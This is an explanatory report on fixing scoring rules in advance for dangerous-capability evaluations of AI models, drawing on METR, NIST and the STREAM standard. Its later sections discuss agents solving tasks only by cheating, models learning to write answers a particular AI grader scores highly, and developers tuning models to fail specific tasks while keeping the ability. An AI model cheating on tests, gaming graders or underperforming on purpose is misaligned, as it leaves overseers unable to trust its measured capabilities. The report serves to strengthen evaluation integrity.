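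A developer can't safely publish a rubric for a weapons question, but it can give the protocol to a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. However, it only proves that the file existed when the hash was published. A developer could publish hashes of ten protocols and later reveal only the one that suits it, so someone has to track how many hashes it publishes.

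*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI research agents, deals with this by giving auditors an error budget. If they accept a 5% total chance of a false claim and split it evenly over five audits, each audit gets 1%. An audit they start and then abandon still uses its share.

### Reporting a rule and fixing it

A developer can report every scoring rule faithfully and still have chosen the rules after seeing the results. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 48% under a majority vote over five attempts, below the cut-off of 50%. Readers can't tell whether the developer chose the majority vote before the run or after finding that pass@5 gave 70%.

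STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, two of which concern timing. For full marks on the first, a developer has to state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before or after the run. For the second, it has to state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it registered this publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, both criteria require only disclosure, so a developer could admit that it registered nothing and still get full marks. Other criteria cover the answer format, any departure from the test designer's recommended scoring, and how closely an AI grader agrees with people.

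NIST released a first draft of its voluntary guidance in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March, as its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its own guidance, which tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they develop or run a test, and to document how they combine repeated attempts. Under this guidance, evaluators may refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, as long as they record what they changed, why, and how this affected the results.

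According to Carro and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question. The International Network adds that these evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce a score without the scoring rule, but a developer could meet the reproducibility requirement with a rule chosen after the run.

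California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. But a framework is a company-wide policy, and publishing one doesn't commit the developer to specific extraction code or a specific rubric for a particular test.

Even basic reporting is often incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of the cases. The paper presents a tool that shows readers such gaps, but leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

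### Separate tasks for elicitation

Evaluators can't fix everything in advance, because a prompt that suits one model may make another underperform. METR therefore adjusts the set-up on one group of tasks and measures performance on another, so that elicitation can differ between models while the scoring stays the same. In an example protocol from March 2024, METR (2024) has evaluators improve the prompt, tools and training on development tasks. They then run the model on separate test tasks, score each run by that task's guidelines, and combine the scores by a stated formula. METR still works this way when it measures time horizons, choosing the agent software on a small development set before it starts on the test tasks.

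If evaluators tune prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, luck can inflate that score. Suppose they tried 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and each prompt had a true score of 50%. If chance affected each prompt's result independently, the best would score about 63%. The International Network describes tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of items for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

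Those shares look wrong for deciding whether a score is above or below a cut-off. They would leave about 46 questions of a 200-question test for the final score, giving a 95% interval of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator who expects a score close to the cut-off should keep most of the questions for the final score.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) describes failures in the final run as spurious if they have nothing to do with ability, such as refusals, formatting mistakes and crashes. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. A failure to reason correctly about a difficult technical concept is real and should be scored as a failure. Some failures fall between these two types because they involve trade-offs, such as when an agent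 checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can patch these during the final run, or try to fix them on the development tasks and then accept whatever failures remain.

METR adds that evaluators should not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total score, and that a third party can read the failed runs to check that each is categorized correctly. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses when it published them, and it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Counting a refused run as a success seems the weakest of the three options, since nobody saw the model do the task. Repeating the run takes longer but provides evidence about whether the model can do it.

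### A model protocol

The following ten rules would settle the main scoring choices before anyone sees a test score.

1. Store the exact prompt, with any solved examples and the characters that separate them, the token limit and the randomness setting. If prompts may differ between models, fix how much tuning each model gets and on which development items.
2. Store the extraction code and its version number. Try it first on development replies from the model under test, because a new model may write its answers in a new style.
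3. Decide how missing answers and refusals count, and tally the two separately. Set a limit above which the score can't rule a capability out.
4. Name the grader, down to the dated version of an AI model, and freeze its instructions and rubric. Decide how many answers experts will regrade, how to sample them and how to correct the score. Jin and colleagues argue that this check needs its own plan, because agreement between AI graders doesn't establish agreement with experts.
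5. Define what earns credit, and record the mark for every part of an answer so that others can apply a different rule.
6. Fix the number of attempts, the budget for each and the way they combine. Include a stopping rule, so that nobody keeps adding runs until the verdict changes.
7. Describe what a legitimate solution looks like, since NIST judges cheating by the evaluator's intent. Tell the model the rules, name the people who will review suspicious runs, and decide how unresolved runs count.
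8. Write the aggregation formula as code, including the weights and the treatment of broken tasks.
9. State the cut-off, its source, whether a score exactly on it counts as reaching it, and how to allow for noise. Gekker and colleagues want people to agree on thresholds during the design phase, and to make them clear enough that experts would reach the same verdict from the same results.
10. List the alternative rules to run alongside the main ones, and decide what happens if they give a different verdict.

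### Two worked examples

Suppose an evaluator has 500 unpublished short-answer questions on hazardous biology, and another has 30 unpublished tasks that involve attacking a simulated network, with ten more for development. Their protocols might look like this:

| Rule | Knowledge test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One prompt for all models, no solved examples, up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning | Two weeks of tuning on the ten development tasks, then no changes |
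| Extraction | Text after the last "Final answer:"; a person reads any reply without one | The flag that the agent submits, with one submission per attempt |
| Missing answers and refusals | Helpful-only model; both count as wrong; no "ruled out" verdict if they exceed 2% | Helpful-only model; rerun after a crash; a refusal blocks a "ruled out" verdict |
| Grader | A dated version of one AI model; experts regrade 200 random answers | A program checks the flag; two people read every successful run |
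| Credit | Every required point and no fatal error | Correct flag only; completed steps go on record as a warning |
| Attempts | Four per question; mean score | Six per task, 50 million tokens each; one success solves the task |
| Cheating | No tools; a leaked question drops out for models and experts alike | Close the loophole and rerun once; after that, score the run both ways |
| Aggregation | Plain average over the questions | Share of tasks solved |
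| Cut-off | 60%, the median expert's score under the same rules; "ruled out" only if the whole 95% interval is lower | 30% of tasks, with the same use of the interval |
| Alternatives | A second AI grader; if the verdicts differ, the capability is not ruled out | Unresolved cheating counts as success; if the verdicts differ, the capability is not ruled out |

On the knowledge test, the score under the first grader is 54%, with an interval from about 50% to 58%, which would rule the capability out. Under the second grader, the score is 57% and the interval extends to about 61%, so the capability is not ruled out and the evaluator moves on to a more realistic test. These intervals ignore uncertainty about the graders' error rates, which would widen them. A developer with no registered rule could have published only the first score.

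Using the interval also gives developers a reason to run bigger tests. For the whole interval to fall below the 60% cut-off, a model has to score about 55.5% or less on a test with 500 questions, but it could score almost 58% on one with 2,000.

On the agent test, the model solves three of the 30 tasks without cheating and two more only by cheating, even after the rerun. Counting only the first three gives an interval from about 3% to 26%, which is below the cut-off. Counting all five gives an interval from 7% to 34%, which extends above it. The evaluator can't rule the capability out, but knows that the verdict depends on the two tasks solved by cheating, so those are the obvious ones to work on further.

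An agent may produce several solutions to a research task, so the protocol also needs a rule for choosing which one counts. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, the auditors keep the final scores sealed until a registered selection rule has picked the solution. They accept a discovery only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its improvement reaches a minimum useful gain.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to check the upper end of the interval rather than the lower end. Suppose the minimum gain is 0.05 and an agent improves on the baseline by 0.08, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.13. The auditors can't certify a discovery, because the true gain may be as small as 0.03. But an evaluator can't rule out that the agent is able to make one, because the true gain may be as large as 0.13. A developer who used the auditors' rule would report that the agent had failed the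 test.

### When the rules have to change

Rules written for one model can fail on another. Gringras planned to set the randomness to zero for every model, but GPT-5.2 didn't support that setting. One set of registered questions turned out not to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at all, and Gringras replaced it through an addendum. The paper lists nine points on which the study departed from the registration or at first appeared to. Four were later resolved, but the others include a different main statistical model. The list is long for a careful study, but readers can judge each change for themselves because the original plan was registered.

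Each amendment to the protocol should state its date, the reason for it and which results its author had already seen. Evaluators can amend the protocol freely before the test scores are opened. Afterwards, they should publish the score under both the old and new rules, and keep the more cautious verdict until an outside reviewer accepts the change. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish between redesigns, additions and bug fixes. METR already labels its time horizons by version and keeps a dated list of changes, so outsiders can see when it corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated recent results.

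Correcting a bug is the easiest departure from a preset scoring protocol to defend. While testing commercial agent software, Gringras found that a faulty search pattern had created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall. Someone caught the error by reading the raw replies beside their scores. Any sensible protocol would let an evaluator correct a score like that. The evaluator should store every output, run the corrected code on all the models and any human answers, and publish both the original and corrected scores. The protocol can also require people to read a fixed number of passes as well as failures, so that they don't look for bugs only where the result is unwelcome.

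Rescoring can't recover text that a model never wrote. Gringras registered a limit of 2,048 tokens for models inside scaffolds, but a configuration error left it at 1,024. Fixing any answers cut off by the lower limit would require a new run.

New tasks can shift a score even if the model hasn't changed, although some formulas limit this. METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks into levels, with level 0 covering tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, each level four times as long as the last. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages to get a total, *L*. The horizon in hours is then:

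*H* = 4*ᴸ* / 60

An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on the two above, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding 50 easy tasks to level 0 would barely affect these figures, because the level would keep the same weight. A plain average over all the tasks would rise, so the old cut-off would no longer correspond to the same level of capability.

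Amendments to the protocol are hardest to trust when they follow a bad result. METR thinks that when a model crosses an early-warning threshold, the right response is often to pause and build a better test, since the first may have been too easy. But it also warns that developers would then face intense pressure to build a test that produces the result they want. One safeguard is to keep the first verdict, and any precautions it requires, in force until the evaluator has registered and run the new test.

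### Can developers game a published protocol?

A developer that knows the scoring rules can train a model to do well or badly under them. In dangerous capability evaluations, a low score usually suits the developer better. METR's elicitation guidelines mention the concern that a developer could tweak a model to fail an evaluation's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder, because evaluators who train and prompt the model themselves may recover the ability.

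The usual answer is to publish the scoring rules and keep the questions secret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests having independent bodies hold the test items under controlled access. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on test data they haven't seen before, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

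Secret questions protect against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned to write answers that a particular AI grader scores highly. An evaluator could give the name of a second grader to a third party before the run and reveal it only afterwards. Having experts regrade a large enough random sample would also catch the problem.

### Strict rules and missed capabilities

A strict protocol can still miss a capability. A model may do something alarming that earns no points, or do badly on the test but impress every expert who uses it. If the protocol made the score final, the evaluator would have to ignore such evidence.

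METR's restriction on discretion suggests avoiding this problem by letting judgement move the verdict in only one direction. Experts could declare, with written reasons, that a capability is present despite a low score. To declare it absent despite a high score, they would first have to register a better test and run it. The same principle applies when a measurement breaks down, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A protocol should allow the verdict "no valid result" and treat it as a failure to rule the capability out.

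Developers can also set rules for the overall judgement in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that its model will move into a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance when they use the model, and a vote by more than half of an expert panel for stronger safeguards. The experts still use their judgement, but the developer and the institutes know beforehand how much it will count.

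Letting any registered rule block a "ruled out" verdict is cautious, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose a model really is below the cut-off, and each of four rules has a 25% chance of putting it above. The chance of a false alarm is then up to 68%, the same figure as for the developer who tries four rules and keeps the lowest score. So the list of alternatives should be short and include only rules the evaluator would be willing to use alone. It should exclude any rule known to misread replies, even if that rule's results look cautious.

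When scoring methods give different results, the cautious reading is the higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the lower score on a test of how well a model resists jailbreaks.
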